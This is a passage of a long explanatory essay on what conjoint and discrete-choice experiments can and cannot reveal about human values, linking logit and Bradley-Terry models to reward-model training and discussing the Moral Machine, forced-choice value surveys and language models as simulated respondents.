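# What conjoint and discrete-choice methods can and cannot reveal about human values for AI

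## How does a choice experiment work, and why is a reward model a version of one?

A conjoint experiment is a survey in which people choose between or rate options that differ in several ways at once. Researchers use many such answers to work out how much each difference matters. *Causal Inference in Conjoint Analysis* (Hainmueller, Hopkins and Yamamoto, 2014) traces the method to marketing research of the early 1970s. Sociologists developed a similar method in the same decade. Economists call this kind of survey a discrete-choice experiment and usually analyse it with a model of utility, a number for how much a person wants an option.

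Researchers now run such surveys to learn what people want from artificial intelligence (AI). AI developers collect very similar data when they show people two answers from a language model and record which one each person prefers. They use this data to train a second model, the reward model, to predict those preferences. Much of the statistics is the same, so much of what survey researchers know about the limits of choice data also applies to reward models.

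### One choice task

Suppose a survey about AI assistants shows a respondent this pair:

| | Assistant A | Assistant B |
|---|---|---|
| Before it acts for the user | Asks first | Does not ask |
| After it has acted | Gives no explanation | Explains what it did |
| The user's data | Stay on the user's device | Go to the developer |

Each row is an attribute, and the entries in a row are levels of that attribute. A column, with one level for every attribute, is a profile. The respondent must pick A or B and cannot answer "neither", so this is a forced choice. Someone who picks A gives up explanations and gets privacy and a say in what the assistant does.

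One such answer reveals little, because the respondent may have cared only about privacy. The survey therefore puts many pairs to many people, and a computer draws every level at random with equal odds. Random assignment prevents a problem that Hainmueller and colleagues call aliasing. If every assistant on the market that asks first also keeps data private, market data cannot show which of the two features people like. In the survey, about half of the profiles that ask first keep data private and about half explain themselves, and the same is true of the profiles that do not ask, so if respondents choose profiles that ask first more often, asking first is the reason.

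Real surveys have more attributes than this one. *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?* (2026) reports an experiment in which each respondent compared eight pairs of hiring systems, with six attributes per system. One attribute was who decides: the AI alone, a human after the AI has screened the applicants, or a human to whom the AI makes suggestions. Another was whether the applicant gets a meaningful explanation. Respondents chose one system from each pair and also rated both for acceptability on a five-point scale.

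### Average effects without a theory of choice

There are two traditions of analysis, with different starting points. Hainmueller and colleagues start with the estimand, the quantity a study sets out to estimate, and leave open how people decide. Their survey about presidential candidates shows why they chose to estimate an average. It described candidates by eight attributes, six with six levels and two with two, which makes 186,624 possible profiles. The 311 respondents evaluated 3,466. Because nearly all the possible profiles never appeared, the survey could not be used to compare one complete profile with another, but it could be used to estimate the effect of a single attribute, averaged over everything else.

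They call this quantity the average marginal component effect, or AMCE. Take one attribute, such as asking first, with levels $a_1$ (asks) and $a_0$ (does not ask). Let $Y_i(a,t,r)$ equal 1 if person $i$ would choose a profile that has level $a$ of this attribute and levels $t$ of its other attributes when the rival profile is $r$, and 0 if not. Then, in slightly simplified notation,

$$\text{AMCE}(a_1,a_0)=\sum_{t,\,r}\;E\big[\,Y_i(a_1,t,r)-Y_i(a_0,t,r)\,\big]\;p(t,r).$$

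The expectation $E$ is an average over the people in the population. The weights $p(t,r)$, called the profile distribution, determine how much each combination of attributes and rival counts toward the AMCE, so different weights can produce a different AMCE. The calculation starts with one assistant, say one that explains itself and sends data to the developer, and one rival. It takes the share of people who would choose this assistant if it asked first and subtracts the share who would choose it if it did not. It repeats this for every other combination and averages the results using the weights.

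Nobody can observe the same person facing the same pair both with and without the change, so Hainmueller and colleagues need three assumptions to estimate the AMCE from actual choices.

- There is no carry-over between tasks. A respondent would make the same choice from a given pair whatever the earlier pairs contained. This fails if somebody who has just seen a very intrusive assistant judges the next one by comparison with it. Researchers can check by setting answers to the first task against answers to later ones.
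- The order of the profiles has no effect. Swapping the left and right columns would not change which assistant the person picks. Researchers can test this too, by estimating the effects separately for each position.
- The profiles are random, and every combination that enters the average has some chance of appearing. The designer guarantees this one.

If, in addition, the level of the attribute is independent of all the other levels in the task, the estimator is a subtraction that fits on the back of an envelope:

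$$\widehat{\text{AMCE}}=\frac{\text{asking profiles that respondents chose}}{\text{all asking profiles}}-\frac{\text{non-asking profiles that respondents chose}}{\text{all non-asking profiles}}.$$

Suppose 1,000 respondents each complete eight tasks, choosing between two assistant profiles each time. They see 16,000 profiles and choose 8,000. If half the profiles ask first, and respondents choose 4,800 of those (60 per cent) and 3,200 of the rest (40 per cent), the estimated effect of asking first is 0.20, or 20 percentage points. In half of the tasks, both assistants ask or neither does, so asking cannot affect which one is chosen. In the other half, the same totals imply that the asking assistant wins 70 per cent of the time, a margin of 40 points over the other assistant.

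Designers sometimes rule out absurd combinations of attributes. In a survey about immigrants, for example, Hainmueller and colleagues allowed high-skill occupations only for people with at least two years of college. Occupation then depends on education, so the analyst has to compare occupations within each level of education and average the results. Choices by the same person also tend to be similar, and standard errors can be badly wrong if the analyst doesn't account for this.

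The approach is attractive because it assumes little about respondents' psychology. The difference in means estimates the AMCE without bias whether respondents weigh every attribute, look at only one, or stop at the first profile that seems good enough. However, the AMCE is an average of choice probabilities and doesn't measure how much anyone wants anything.

### Utility with a random term

Economists wanted such a statement partly because they needed to predict choices among options that did not yet exist. In the early 1970s the San Francisco region was building a new rail system, BART, and the economist Daniel McFadden tried to forecast its use before it opened. The official forecast was that BART would carry about 15 per cent of trips to work. McFadden surveyed individual travellers, modelled their choices among the existing ways to travel, and predicted 6.3 per cent. The actual figure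 in 1975 was 6.2 per cent. In a 2002 article for Access Magazine, McFadden conceded that the forecast had been right partly for the wrong reasons. The model had overestimated both how far people would walk to a station and how many would keep taking the bus. A choice model can therefore predict a total correctly while being wrong about the behaviour that produces it, which matters when the aim is to learn about people's values.

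McFadden (1972) set out the model behind this work in *Conditional Logit Analysis of Qualitative Choice Behavior*. It splits a person's utility for each option into two parts, $U_A=V_A+\varepsilon_A$ and $U_B=V_B+\varepsilon_B$. The researcher models $V$ as a function of the attributes and treats $\varepsilon$ as random. $\varepsilon$ includes everything else that affects the choice, such as a passing mood or a careless click. The person picks the option with the higher total, so if $d=V_A-V_B$, they pick A whenever $\varepsilon_B<\varepsilon_A+d$.

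To turn this into a probability, the model needs a distribution for the random terms. The usual assumption is that they are independent of each other and follow the standard Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve for which the chance of a value below $x$ is $\exp(-e^{-x})$. If $\varepsilon_A$ happens to equal $x$, the person picks A with probability $\exp(-e^{-(x+d)})$. Averaging over all values of $x$, and substituting $u=e^{-x}$ on the way, gives

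$$P(A)=\int_{-\infty}^{\infty}e^{-e^{-(x+d)}}\,e^{-x}e^{-e^{-x}}\,dx=\int_0^{\infty}e^{-u(1+e^{-d})}\,du=\frac{1}{1+e^{-d}}=\frac{e^{V_A}}{e^{V_A}+e^{V_B}}.$$

This is the logit formula for two options. The function $1/(1+e^{-d})$ is the logistic function, written $\sigma(d)$ below. It equals one half when the two options are equally good and approaches 1 as A's advantage grows.

Anyone who fits a logit model makes a substantive assumption about the noise, which is that the unobserved part of utility has a Gumbel distribution. Train (2012), in *Logit*, a textbook chapter, recounts that the psychologist Duncan Luce derived the logit formula in 1959 from axioms about choice probabilities, and that McFadden completed the analysis in 1974 by showing that the formula holds only if unobserved utility has this type of distribution. *Semiparametric Preference Optimization* (2025) avoids this assumption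 for language models. It keeps the idea that choices depend on a difference in utility but leaves open the shape of the curve relating that difference to the probability of a choice.

In the assistant survey, the simplest version of $V$ is a weighted sum,

$$V=\beta_{\text{ask}}x_{\text{ask}}+\beta_{\text{explain}}x_{\text{explain}}+\beta_{\text{private}}x_{\text{private}},$$

where each $x$ is 1 if the assistant has the feature and 0 if it lacks it. A coefficient is the amount that its feature adds to the log-odds of winning the choice. If two assistants are otherwise alike and $\beta_{\text{ask}}$ is 0.85, the one that asks first wins with probability $\sigma(0.85)$, about 70 per cent. The same coefficient does less when the contest is already lopsided. An assistant that leads by 2 units on other grounds wins 88 per cent of the time without asking and about 95 per cent with it. So a single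 coefficient corresponds to many different effects on probability, and the AMCE is an average of effects of that kind.

The unit of these coefficients is arbitrary, because multiplying every $V$ and every random term by ten leaves each person's choices unchanged. Bierlaire's *Derivation of the logit model* includes an explicit scale $\mu$, which is large when there is little noise, and shows that choices determine only the products $\mu\beta$. Analysts conventionally set $\mu$ to 1 and report the products as if they were the coefficients. As $\mu$ approaches zero, the predicted choice approaches a coin flip regardless of the attributes, and as $\mu$ grows without limit, the predicted probability of choosing the better option approaches 1.

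The convention is harmless within one group of people because the scale cancels from any ratio of coefficients. If $\beta_{\text{private}}$ is twice $\beta_{\text{ask}}$, privacy counts for twice as much in utility. But comparing coefficients between groups can mislead. In *Comparing Logit and Probit Coefficients Across Groups*, Allison writes the model with an adjustable amount of noise, so that the logit coefficient is the underlying effect divided by that amount. Suppose the coefficient on privacy is 1.6 for engineers and 0.8 for everyone else. The engineers may care twice as much about privacy, or they may equally well care the same amount and answer with half the noise, perhaps because they understood the question better.

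### The same formula with a neural network inside

Reward models use a formula that statisticians know as the Bradley–Terry model, after a 1952 paper on paired comparisons. For a prompt $x$ and two responses $y_1$ and $y_2$, it reads

$$P(y_1\text{ preferred to }y_2)=\sigma\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big).$$

With $V$ in place of $r$, this is the two-option logit. Rawat (2026) states this explicitly in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*. In *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026) explain that the prompt corresponds to the situation in which somebody chooses, and the possible responses to the options. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) also describes standard reward-model training as maximum-likelihood estimation of a random utility model with Gumbel noise. The difference is in the utility function. A reward model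 replaces the three coefficients on three named features with a neural network that has a very large number of parameters and takes the full text as input.

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes how developers train and use a reward model. They start with a language model that can already follow instructions, have it write several answers to each prompt, and ask annotators which of two answers is better. The reward model is a language model with a small extra layer that converts the network's internal state at the end of the text into one score. Training adjusts the network to reduce the loss $-\log\sigma\big(r(x,y_c)-r(x,y_r)\big)$, averaged over the data, where $y_c$ is the answer the annotator chose and $y_r$ is the one the annotator rejected. If the chosen answer scores 0.85 higher, the loss is 0.36. If it scores 0.85 lower, the loss is 1.21, and training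 adjusts the scores more strongly to match the annotator's choice. The trained reward model then replaces the annotators in scoring new answers from the language model. A reinforcement-learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely, with a penalty for moving so far from the original model that the scores become unreliable. Lambert describes this procedure as part of a longer training process that now also includes tasks with checkable answers, and says it is used mainly for style and for preferences that are hard to quantify.

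Direct preference optimisation (DPO) fits the same choice model without a separate reward model. Rawat goes through the algebra behind it. At the optimum of the procedure above, an answer's reward equals a multiple of the log of the ratio of its probability under the trained language model to its probability under the original one, plus a constant that depends only on the prompt. The constant cancels when the rewards of two answers to the same prompt are subtracted, so developers can put the log-ratios into the logit formula and train the language model directly on the comparisons.

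The constant shows that scores, like utilities, have no natural zero. Since annotators compare answers to the same prompt, their choices do not determine how scores for one prompt relate to scores for another. A score of 3 for a recipe and 1 for a legal answer is therefore no evidence that the recipe is better. In a small worked example, Rawat recovers rewards that are 0.76 too low in one situation and 0.10 too high in another, yet every predicted preference is exactly right.

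### Where the data differ

Lambert describes the Bradley–Terry form as an approximation that often works well. Survey researchers might say the same of their logit models, but their data have two advantages that the usual reward-model data lack.

In a survey, the researcher specifies the attributes and assigns them at random. An annotator instead compares two whole texts, one of which may be longer, friendlier, better organised and more accurate all at once, so the effects of these features are aliased. Researchers can measure the features afterwards. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026), for example, analyses 29,347 rated responses from conversations with 1,396 participants and looks at features such as lists and headings, variety of vocabulary and the language of refusals. Such measurements yield only associations. If thorough answers tend to have headings, a reward model may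 learn to score headings highly even though people liked the thoroughness. This hardly matters for predicting the next annotator's choice, but it does matter once a language model trains against the score, because headings are much easier to produce than thoroughness.

Survey researchers also know which respondent made each choice. A respondent in a conjoint study often completes ten to twenty tasks (Liu and Zhang, 2026, *Tabular Foundation Models for Discrete Choice Estimation*). These repeated choices form panel data, which let an analyst see whether that person leans consistently one way. The standard training record for a reward model consists of a prompt, a chosen answer and a rejected answer. Even if the developer has recorded who the annotators were, the loss function doesn't use their identities and treats all comparisons as if one person with one set of utilities had made them. The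 AMCE is an average over the population the researcher sampled, but a reward model usually has no defined population and reflects its annotators in proportion to how much labelling each did.

### Four questions about the same choices

Even with ideal data, "what do people value?" can mean at least four things. Suppose ten people rank three assistants: one that always asks before it acts, one that asks only before actions it cannot undo, and one that never asks. Six people rank the always-asking assistant first, the sometimes-asking one second, and the never-asking one last. The other four rank the sometimes-asking assistant first, the never-asking one second, and the always-asking one last.

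Which option wins more choices? If everybody compares every pair, the sometimes-asking assistant wins 14 of its 20 contests and the always-asking one wins 12. (This count of wins is the Borda score, named after an eighteenth-century voting theorist.)

Which option do most people prefer? That is the always-asking assistant, which beats each of the others by six people to four.

The rankings don't show how strong each person's preference is. The six may barely notice the difference, while the four would stop using an assistant that kept interrupting them. A logit model measures strength by how consistently people choose, so it can't distinguish strong preferences from careful answers.

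Pooled choices alone can't show whether people disagree with each other or each person's choices vary. Suppose comparisons between the always-asking and the sometimes-asking assistant split 60 to 40. That split could come from six people who always choose the always-asking assistant and four who always choose the other, or from ten people who each choose the always-asking assistant six times in ten. To distinguish the two cases, the analyst needs repeated choices by identified people and a model that lets utilities differ between them, such as a mixed logit.

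## Do forced choices in a survey show what people value?

All four questions rest on the assumption that somebody who picks A over B has revealed something about what they value. But a respondent in a forced-choice survey has to pick one, even if they think that both are wrong or that the difference between them should not count. Researchers have argued about this most over the Moral Machine, a huge online survey about whom a self-driving car should kill.

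### The Moral Machine

The Moral Machine, a website launched in June 2016, showed visitors a car with failed brakes that could stay on course or swerve. Either way the car would kill one group of characters and spare another, and the visitor clicked on the outcome they preferred. *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) reports 39.61 million of these decisions by millions of people in 233 countries and territories.

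Users saw the dilemmas in sessions of 13. Each group had one to five members, chosen from 20 characters that included a baby in a pushchair, a doctor, a homeless person, a criminal, a dog and a cat. One dilemma per session was completely random. The other twelve, drawn from about 26 million possibilities, included two for each of six contrasts: men against women, young against old, fit against less fit, higher against lower social status, humans against pets, and more lives against fewer. In these twelve, the site also randomised who would die if the car did nothing, whether one group was inside the car, and whether the pedestrians were crossing legally. Users could not answer that the car should ignore who the people were.

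Awad and colleagues estimated an AMCE for each of nine factors. The largest were for sparing humans over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. The AMCE for age was 0.49, which means that in dilemmas between young and old people, respondents spared the young about 75 per cent of the time and the old about 25 per cent. Smaller effects favoured women, fit people, people of higher status and pedestrians crossing legally.

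The effects differed between countries. Awad and colleagues took the 130 countries with at least 100 respondents, put the nine effects on a common scale, and used a clustering algorithm to sort the countries into three groups with similar results. The Western cluster contains North America and much of Europe. The Eastern cluster includes Japan, Taiwan, Indonesia, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia. The Southern cluster consists of Latin America, France and some territories with French influence. The preference for the young was weakest in the Eastern cluster and strongest in the Southern one. People in the Southern cluster also had a much weaker preference for humans over pets and an unusually strong preference for women.

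Awad and colleagues warn that the visitors chose to take part, so they are not a representative sample. But a representative sample would have faced the same two pictures, and the researchers based a conclusion about policy on the responses. In 2017 a German ethics commission on automated driving had ruled out distinguishing between victims by personal features such as age. Awad and colleagues wrote that this clashes with a strong public preference for sparing the young. They thought policymakers need not follow that preference but should expect a backlash when a car first sacrifices children.

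### When equal treatment is an option

The psychologists Yochanan Bigman and Kurt Gray responded with their own survey in *Nature* in 2020. They dropped the accident scenarios and asked eight general questions about how to program the cars, one for each factor except species. For age, respondents could choose to kill children and save elderly people, do the reverse, or treat both groups equally. Equal treatment was the most common answer to every question except whether to save many people or few. On age, 77.3 per cent chose it in their first study and 61.1 per cent in their second, according to Paulo, Kirchmair and Bigman (2025), in *Impartiality Preferences in Sacrificial Moral Dilemmas Involving Autonomous Vehicles*.

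Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2020), in *Reply to: Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, objected to the wording of Bigman and Gray's answers. The word "kill" appears in the first two answers but not in the one about equality. Bigman and Gray could just as accurately have described the equality answer as killing children and elderly people indiscriminately, which sounds much worse. Their second study used less favourable wording than the first, and support for equal treatment fell by 16 to 27 percentage points on half the questions.

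Awad and colleagues also argued that the Moral Machine allowed for equal treatment. A user who thinks age should not count can ignore it and decide on something else, such as who is crossing legally. If millions of users had done so, the AMCE for age would have been close to zero. This is correct, but it shows only that age influenced the choices, not whether the people it influenced want cars to take age into account.

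An AMCE of 0.49, or a split of about 75 to 25 in a forced choice, is compatible with a large majority opposing any rule that favours the young. Suppose that 77 people in every 100 want cars to ignore age and the other 23 want them to favour the young. The split would be 75 to 25 if 52 of the 77, about two thirds, used age as a tie-breaker and spared the young when they had to choose. This example doesn't estimate what happened, because the two surveys had different respondents.

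The most useful part of the reply is previously unpublished data from the Moral Machine team. After the dilemmas, users could set nine sliders to show how much each factor should matter, with equal treatment at the midpoint. Among the 585,531 users who moved at least one slider, the answers confirmed the strong preferences for humans, more lives, the young and people crossing legally. For gender and fitness, where the forced choices had found only weak preferences, the most common position was the midpoint. Social status was the exception, because users had favoured people of higher status in the dilemmas but most often set the slider to equal treatment.

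The sliders are an imperfect test because each one started at an estimate of the user's preference, based on the choices they had just made. Someone who wanted equality had to drag the slider away from that estimate. This strengthens the result for status, where users did move away from the estimate, and weakens the result for age.

Paulo and colleagues think that "equally" is too vague. Suppose that a car will hit a woman unless it swerves into a man. Tossing a coin gives them the same chance of survival. Staying on course gives the woman no chance, but it also ignores sex. Both rules are impartial, because impartiality only excludes certain reasons for a decision. It doesn't determine the decision, so a car that ignores age, for example, still needs some rule for whom to hit.

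They therefore gave 102 participants three dilemmas (a child or an elderly person, a doctor or a homeless person, a man or a woman) and each time offered an impartial rule, which was to do nothing, to choose at random, or to alternate between the two kinds of victim. Participants chose the impartial rule in 68 per cent of cases, and more often when it was to do nothing (76 per cent) than to choose at random (67 per cent) or to alternate (61 per cent). Some of the support for doing nothing may come from people who think it worse to steer a car into somebody, rather than from support for impartiality. The sample is also small, and Bigman co-wrote the paper, but the differences between dilemmas are large.

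| | Forced choice | Slider with a midpoint | "Treat equally" offered | Specific impartial rule offered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | Strongly favours the young | Favours the young | 77%, then 61%, choose equality | 41% choose the rule |
| Social status | Favours higher status | Equality most common | Equality most common | 74% choose the rule |
| Gender | Weakly favours women | Equality most common | Equality most common | 90% choose the rule |

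We can infer from people's forced choice of A that they want a rule favouring A only if we assume they would still favour A when the rule could ignore the difference. This assumption looks safe for the number of lives, because people still wanted to save more lives when Bigman and Gray gave them the option of equal treatment. It is false for social status and gender. For age, the answer changes with the wording, so the 0.49 alone is not enough to base a policy on.

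### Five values and ten dilemmas

*The Constitutional Coverage Trilemma in AI Governance* (Mitic, Sedahmed and colleagues, 2026), a study of language models, makes a similar inference from forced choices. The researchers asked US adults to choose between safety, helpfulness, honesty, autonomy and equity. They wrote one dilemma for each of the ten pairs of values, with two possible responses by an AI. Participants answered every dilemma twice, the second time with the options reversed. The 1,649 people in the final sample made the same choice both times for 79.3 per cent of pairs on average. For each person, the researchers dropped the other pairs and scored each value by the share of remaining pairs in which the person chose it.

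Safety came first for 32.6 per cent of participants, honesty for 22.6, autonomy for 19.2, helpfulness for 18.1 and equity for 7.6. When the researchers put the same dilemmas to AI models, none of the 23 in their main comparison had autonomy or helpfulness as its top value. They conclude that 37 per cent of users have a top value that no model shares.

The scores look like weights, as if a person with 0.4 on safety and 0.2 on honesty cared twice as much about safety. They are only counts of wins. Take someone who answers all ten pairs consistently and transitively, meaning that if they choose safety over honesty and honesty over equity, they also choose safety over equity. Each value appears in four pairs. The person's first value wins all four, the second wins three, and so on down to the last, which wins none. Dividing by ten gives

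$$\frac{4}{10},\ \frac{3}{10},\ \frac{2}{10},\ \frac{1}{10},\ \frac{0}{10}\;=\;0.4,\ 0.3,\ 0.2,\ 0.1,\ 0.$$

The strength of a person's preferences cannot affect these scores. Someone who would never use an unsafe assistant gets the same scores as someone who has the same ranking but hardly cares about any of it.

This matters for two of the study's claims. Mitic and colleagues use the gap between a person's top two scores to measure how strongly they prefer the first value. They write that people who put equity first care about it sharply, because their average gap is 0.203, compared with 0.079 for people who put safety first. When a person's choices are transitive, this gap is always 0.1, and it can be larger only if some choices run in a circle or some pairs have dropped out. They also report that no value gets more than half of any model's total weight. But a respondent with ten consistent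 answers cannot give any value more than 0.4, and a score can pass 0.5 only if the respondent is inconsistent on at least three pairs. The highest score in the audit, GPT-5's 0.394 for safety, is close to the 0.4 limit for consistent answers.

In *Ranked-choice conjoint experiments*, Robinson, Ahrenshop and Kosmidis (2026) split each respondent's ranking of several profiles into pairs. The resulting AMCEs were similar to those from forced choices but more precise, with standard errors up to 55 per cent smaller when people ranked six profiles. That saves money, but rankings still don't show how strongly people prefer one profile to another, and respondents still can't reject them all.

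Dropped pairs might carry some information about strength. If a participant chooses equity consistently in its four pairs but changes their answer in the other six, equity gets a score of 1. That score is a fair description if the changed answers mean that the participant has no preference among the other values.

Mitic and colleagues argue from response times that changed answers reflect indifference. Participants changed their answers most often in the dilemmas that took longest to answer (the rank correlation across the ten dilemmas was 0.84). The same person also took 9 seconds longer on average over pairs where they changed their answer than over pairs where they did not. Careless clicking is unlikely to produce this pattern, since careless people tend to answer quickly. But people can also hesitate because they care a great deal about both values and can't decide between them. Answers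 changed most often (26.7 per cent) in the dilemma between honesty and equity, which was about how to present contested research on racial achievement gaps. It is unlikely that everyone who wavered there was indifferent.

A simpler problem with the scores is that each pair of values is compared in only one story. In the story for helpfulness against autonomy, a user with little in savings wants to resign after a bad day. The "helpful" response takes the user through their finances before writing the resignation letter, and the "autonomy" response just writes it. In the story for safety against helpfulness, a user wants a schedule for coming off antidepressants without a doctor, and the "helpful" response provides one. So helpfulness means slowing the user down in one story and doing as they ask in the other. When 64 per cent choose the helpful response about the resignation, they may be ranking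 two values or merely giving their opinion on hasty resignations. Using several stories for each pair would help to separate these explanations.

The choices suggest that the stories influenced people's answers. Only 504 participants answered all ten pairs consistently, and 22.6 per cent of those had a transitive ranking, compared with the 11.7 per cent expected from random answers. Mitic and colleagues accept that people's trade-offs depend on the scenario, so they use scores instead of rankings. That approach is reasonable, but it makes it harder to say that 19.2 per cent of people put autonomy first in general.

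### Treating changed answers as errors

Political scientists have also studied changed answers, which they usually regard as mistakes. In *Correcting Measurement Error Bias in Conjoint Survey Experiments*, Clayton, Horiuchi and colleagues (2026) repeated eight published conjoint studies with new respondents. After five tasks, each respondent saw the first one again with the left and right profiles swapped. Respondents picked the same profile 77 per cent of the time on average (73.0 to 80.7 per cent across the studies), compared with the 50 per cent expected from random choice. None of the 9,472 people in the team's surveys reported noticing the repetition.

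Comparing profiles seems harder than answering ordinary questions. In a separate survey, repeated after about a week, respondents gave the same answer to questions about party and policy between 86.7 and 97.4 per cent of the time. They gave the same answer to conjoint tasks with similar content 79.5 per cent of the time.

To correct for this, Clayton and colleagues assume that a respondent has a true preference between two profiles and reports the opposite with probability $\tau$. Two answers to the same task agree if both are right or both are wrong, so

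$$\text{agreement}=(1-\tau)^2+\tau^2=1-2\tau(1-\tau).$$

Agreement of 77 per cent implies that $\tau$ is about 0.13. If $\rho$ is the true share of people who prefer a given profile, the share who report preferring it is $\rho(1-\tau)+(1-\rho)\tau$, which equals $\tau+(1-2\tau)\rho$. An AMCE is a difference between two such shares, so the constant $\tau$ cancels and the estimate is the true difference multiplied by $1-2\tau$. Dividing by that factor corrects the estimate. If asking first had an estimated effect of 20 points, as in the earlier example, the corrected effect would be about 27.

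Uncorrected AMCEs have the same problem as logit coefficients when one group's answers are noisier than another's. If the true effect is 30 points in both groups, but one group gives the same answer to a repeated task 90 per cent of the time and the other 70 per cent, the estimated effects will be 27 and 19 points. Clayton and colleagues found that younger, male and non-white respondents were often less consistent. When they corrected 1,870 differences between groups, about 82 per cent became larger, 12 per cent became smaller and 5 per cent changed sign. In one of the original studies, Republicans had seemed more opposed than Democrats to admitting migrants who work as house cleaners, but after the correction Democrats seemed more opposed.

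Dividing the AMCE by $1-2\tau$ to correct for response error assumes that people have a true preference that they sometimes misreport. If a person is indifferent and chooses at random, their 50 per cent chance of picking either profile accurately records their attitude. The uncorrected AMCE is then the right average, and the correction would exaggerate how much people care. Clayton and colleagues have some support for treating changed answers as errors, because they found no systematic link between the content of the profiles and how often people changed their answers. The five-value study found a clear link, with the rate of changed answers ranging from 11.5 per cent for the resignation letter to 26.7 per cent for honesty against equity. A single error rate may therefore suit ordinary conjoint profiles but be wrong for moral dilemmas.

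Neither reading helps with the Moral Machine's problem, because a user who wants cars to ignore social status may still save the doctor every time they are forced to choose. Their answers would be consistent, so repeating the question would not reveal that they wanted status ignored.

### Do the answers predict behaviour?

Noisy answers can still predict what people do. Clayton and colleagues criticise how others analyse conjoint data, but they credit the method with strong external validity, citing, among others, a 2015 study by Hainmueller, Hangartner and Yamamoto. Some Swiss municipalities had held referendums on individual applications for citizenship. The researchers asked survey respondents to judge hypothetical applicants and compared the effect of each characteristic with its effect in the real votes. The effects were similar, and the match was closest when respondents saw two applicants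 side by side.

This is good evidence that people aren't clicking at random or just saying what sounds respectable. How far it applies to AI depends on the question. A company that asks which of two assistants people would rather use can later compare the answers with what customers choose. Answers about whom a self-driving car should spare can't be checked against purchases, because buying a car doesn't involve choosing between victims. Awad and colleagues conceded in their reply that they could collect only hypothetical choices.

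A survey that predicts behaviour does not necessarily measure values. If voters are prejudiced against applicants from some countries, a good survey will predict votes that reflect the prejudice. Some of those voters might be ashamed of it, and few would want an AI system to copy it.

### Values that are not on the list

A choice experiment can only estimate the importance of attributes that the designer included. The assistant survey in the previous section left out the assistant's truthfulness, which people mention most in open-ended answers.

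Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026), in *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, analysed the answers of 1,500 people in 75 countries who had described in a few sentences how an AI should behave. Truthfulness came up in 49 per cent of the answers, and no other value reached a quarter. Politeness appeared in 22 per cent, being easy to understand in 19, and caution, such as admitting uncertainty, in 18. Another 18 per cent objected to an AI that is biased or tries to influence its users. Several of these wishes fit none of the five values that Mitic and colleagues offered. People also disagreed about things a survey designer might not think to ask, such as how human an AI should seem. Of the 15 per cent who mentioned this, 57 per cent wanted it to be human-like and 33 per cent did not.

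Leaving out an attribute can also distort the results for the others. Respondents may guess that an assistant that explains its actions is also more truthful. The estimated effect of explanations will then include some of their preference for truthfulness, and a developer who adds fluent but false explanations will get a weaker response than the survey predicted. Stating the assistant's accuracy in each profile would prevent that particular guess.

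Open answers can't replace choices. They averaged 40 words, so they mostly contain whatever came to mind first. Only 2 per cent asked for privacy, which doesn't show that the other 98 per cent don't care about it. Two people who independently sorted a sample of the answers into categories agreed only moderately. It makes sense to use open questions first to find the attributes, then a choice experiment to see what people will give up for them. Many answers also contained conditions, such as wanting the AI never to sound human unless the user asks for it. A designer can include a conditional rule like that as a level of an attribute, but first has to know that people want it.

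### Language models as respondents

Long surveys of real people are expensive, so some researchers have proposed using language models to simulate the respondents. In *Multi-dimensional Bias in Modeling Multi-dimensional Preferences*, Hung, Midha and colleagues (2026) tried this with six published conjoint studies. They gave each simulated respondent the demographic details of a real one and showed it the same profiles.

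The results got worse as the test became more demanding. All five models reproduced how often people chose each level of each attribute. The estimated effects often had the right sign, but the typical error in their size was frequently more than 5 percentage points, which is as large as the median effect in a set of well-known conjoint studies. The models reproduced differences between groups of respondents even less reliably, and none passed the test of matching individual people's choices. Switching from one model to another often changed the estimates by more than sampling error would. The models could well do worse on a new survey, since these studies were famous and may have been in the training data.

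Hung and colleagues chose affordable models such as GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which are far behind the best models of late 2026. Newer models may do better, but researchers would first have to check them against human answers, which often don't exist for new questions about AI. The five-value study gives another reason for caution, although its models were answering for themselves rather than imitating people. On the resignation letter, the helpful response was favoured in 64 per cent of consistent human answers and 98 per cent of those from the 23 models. Anyone who had used those models in place of people would have missed a minority of more than a third.

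### Choices and values

Even if a survey avoided all these faults, with real respondents, a complete list of attributes and no careless answers, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) would still object to treating its results as human values. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, they argue that people construct preferences from their reasons and values in a particular context, so different values can lead to the same preference. A participant who wants the AI to write the resignation letter straight away may believe that adults should run their own lives, or may just hate being lectured. People with these different motives might choose differently in another dilemma, about a cancer patient who wants to give up chemotherapy for an alternative treatment.

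Their second objection is to putting all values on a single scale. A utility function requires that a person can weigh any value against any other, but some values may be incommensurable, so that no amount of one makes up for the loss of the other. A forced choice hides this, because someone who finds two options impossible to compare must still click on one. They add that utility theory doesn't specify which preferences are acceptable. They would rather align an AI system with standards that suit its social role, such as that of an assistant, and have the people it affects negotiate those standards.

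The best reply is that choices can be evidence about values without being values themselves, and that a negotiation over standards needs this evidence as well. People who agree on a principle often disagree about cases. Half of the respondents in Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale's data wanted truthfulness, but some meant the consensus of experts and others meant views that experts would reject. Asking them to choose between two answers to a medical question would quickly expose the disagreement that a statement in favour of truth conceals. Negotiators will also have to choose between drafts eventually, and a choice experiment can use draft rules as its profiles, including a rule to ignore the disputed feature.

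I find this reply persuasive for surveys that ask about rules, let people reject both options and ask for their reasons. It is much less persuasive for ordinary forced choices, and it doesn't address the point about which preferences are acceptable. The Moral Machine's users favoured people of higher status in their choices, but when they then set the slider, the most common setting was equality. Choice data alone would not have revealed this difference and cannot settle which response an AI system should follow.

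## How much does the result depend on which options were shown?

Someone may want an assistant to ask first in one situation and find it irritating in another. Neither answer is a mistake, but an AMCE combines them into a single number, because it averages over the respondents, the profile's other attributes and the rival profile. If researchers show a different mix of options, the same people with the same preferences can produce a different AMCE, sometimes with the opposite sign. (Reward models depend in a similar way on which pairs of answers the annotators compare.)

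### An effect that changes sign

Suppose that people are 30 percentage points more likely to choose an assistant that asks before acting when the task is high-stakes, such as moving their savings, and 10 points less likely when it is low-stakes, such as sorting photos. If a share $s$ of the tasks in the survey is high-stakes, the average effect of asking, in points, is

$$30s-10(1-s)=40s-10.$$

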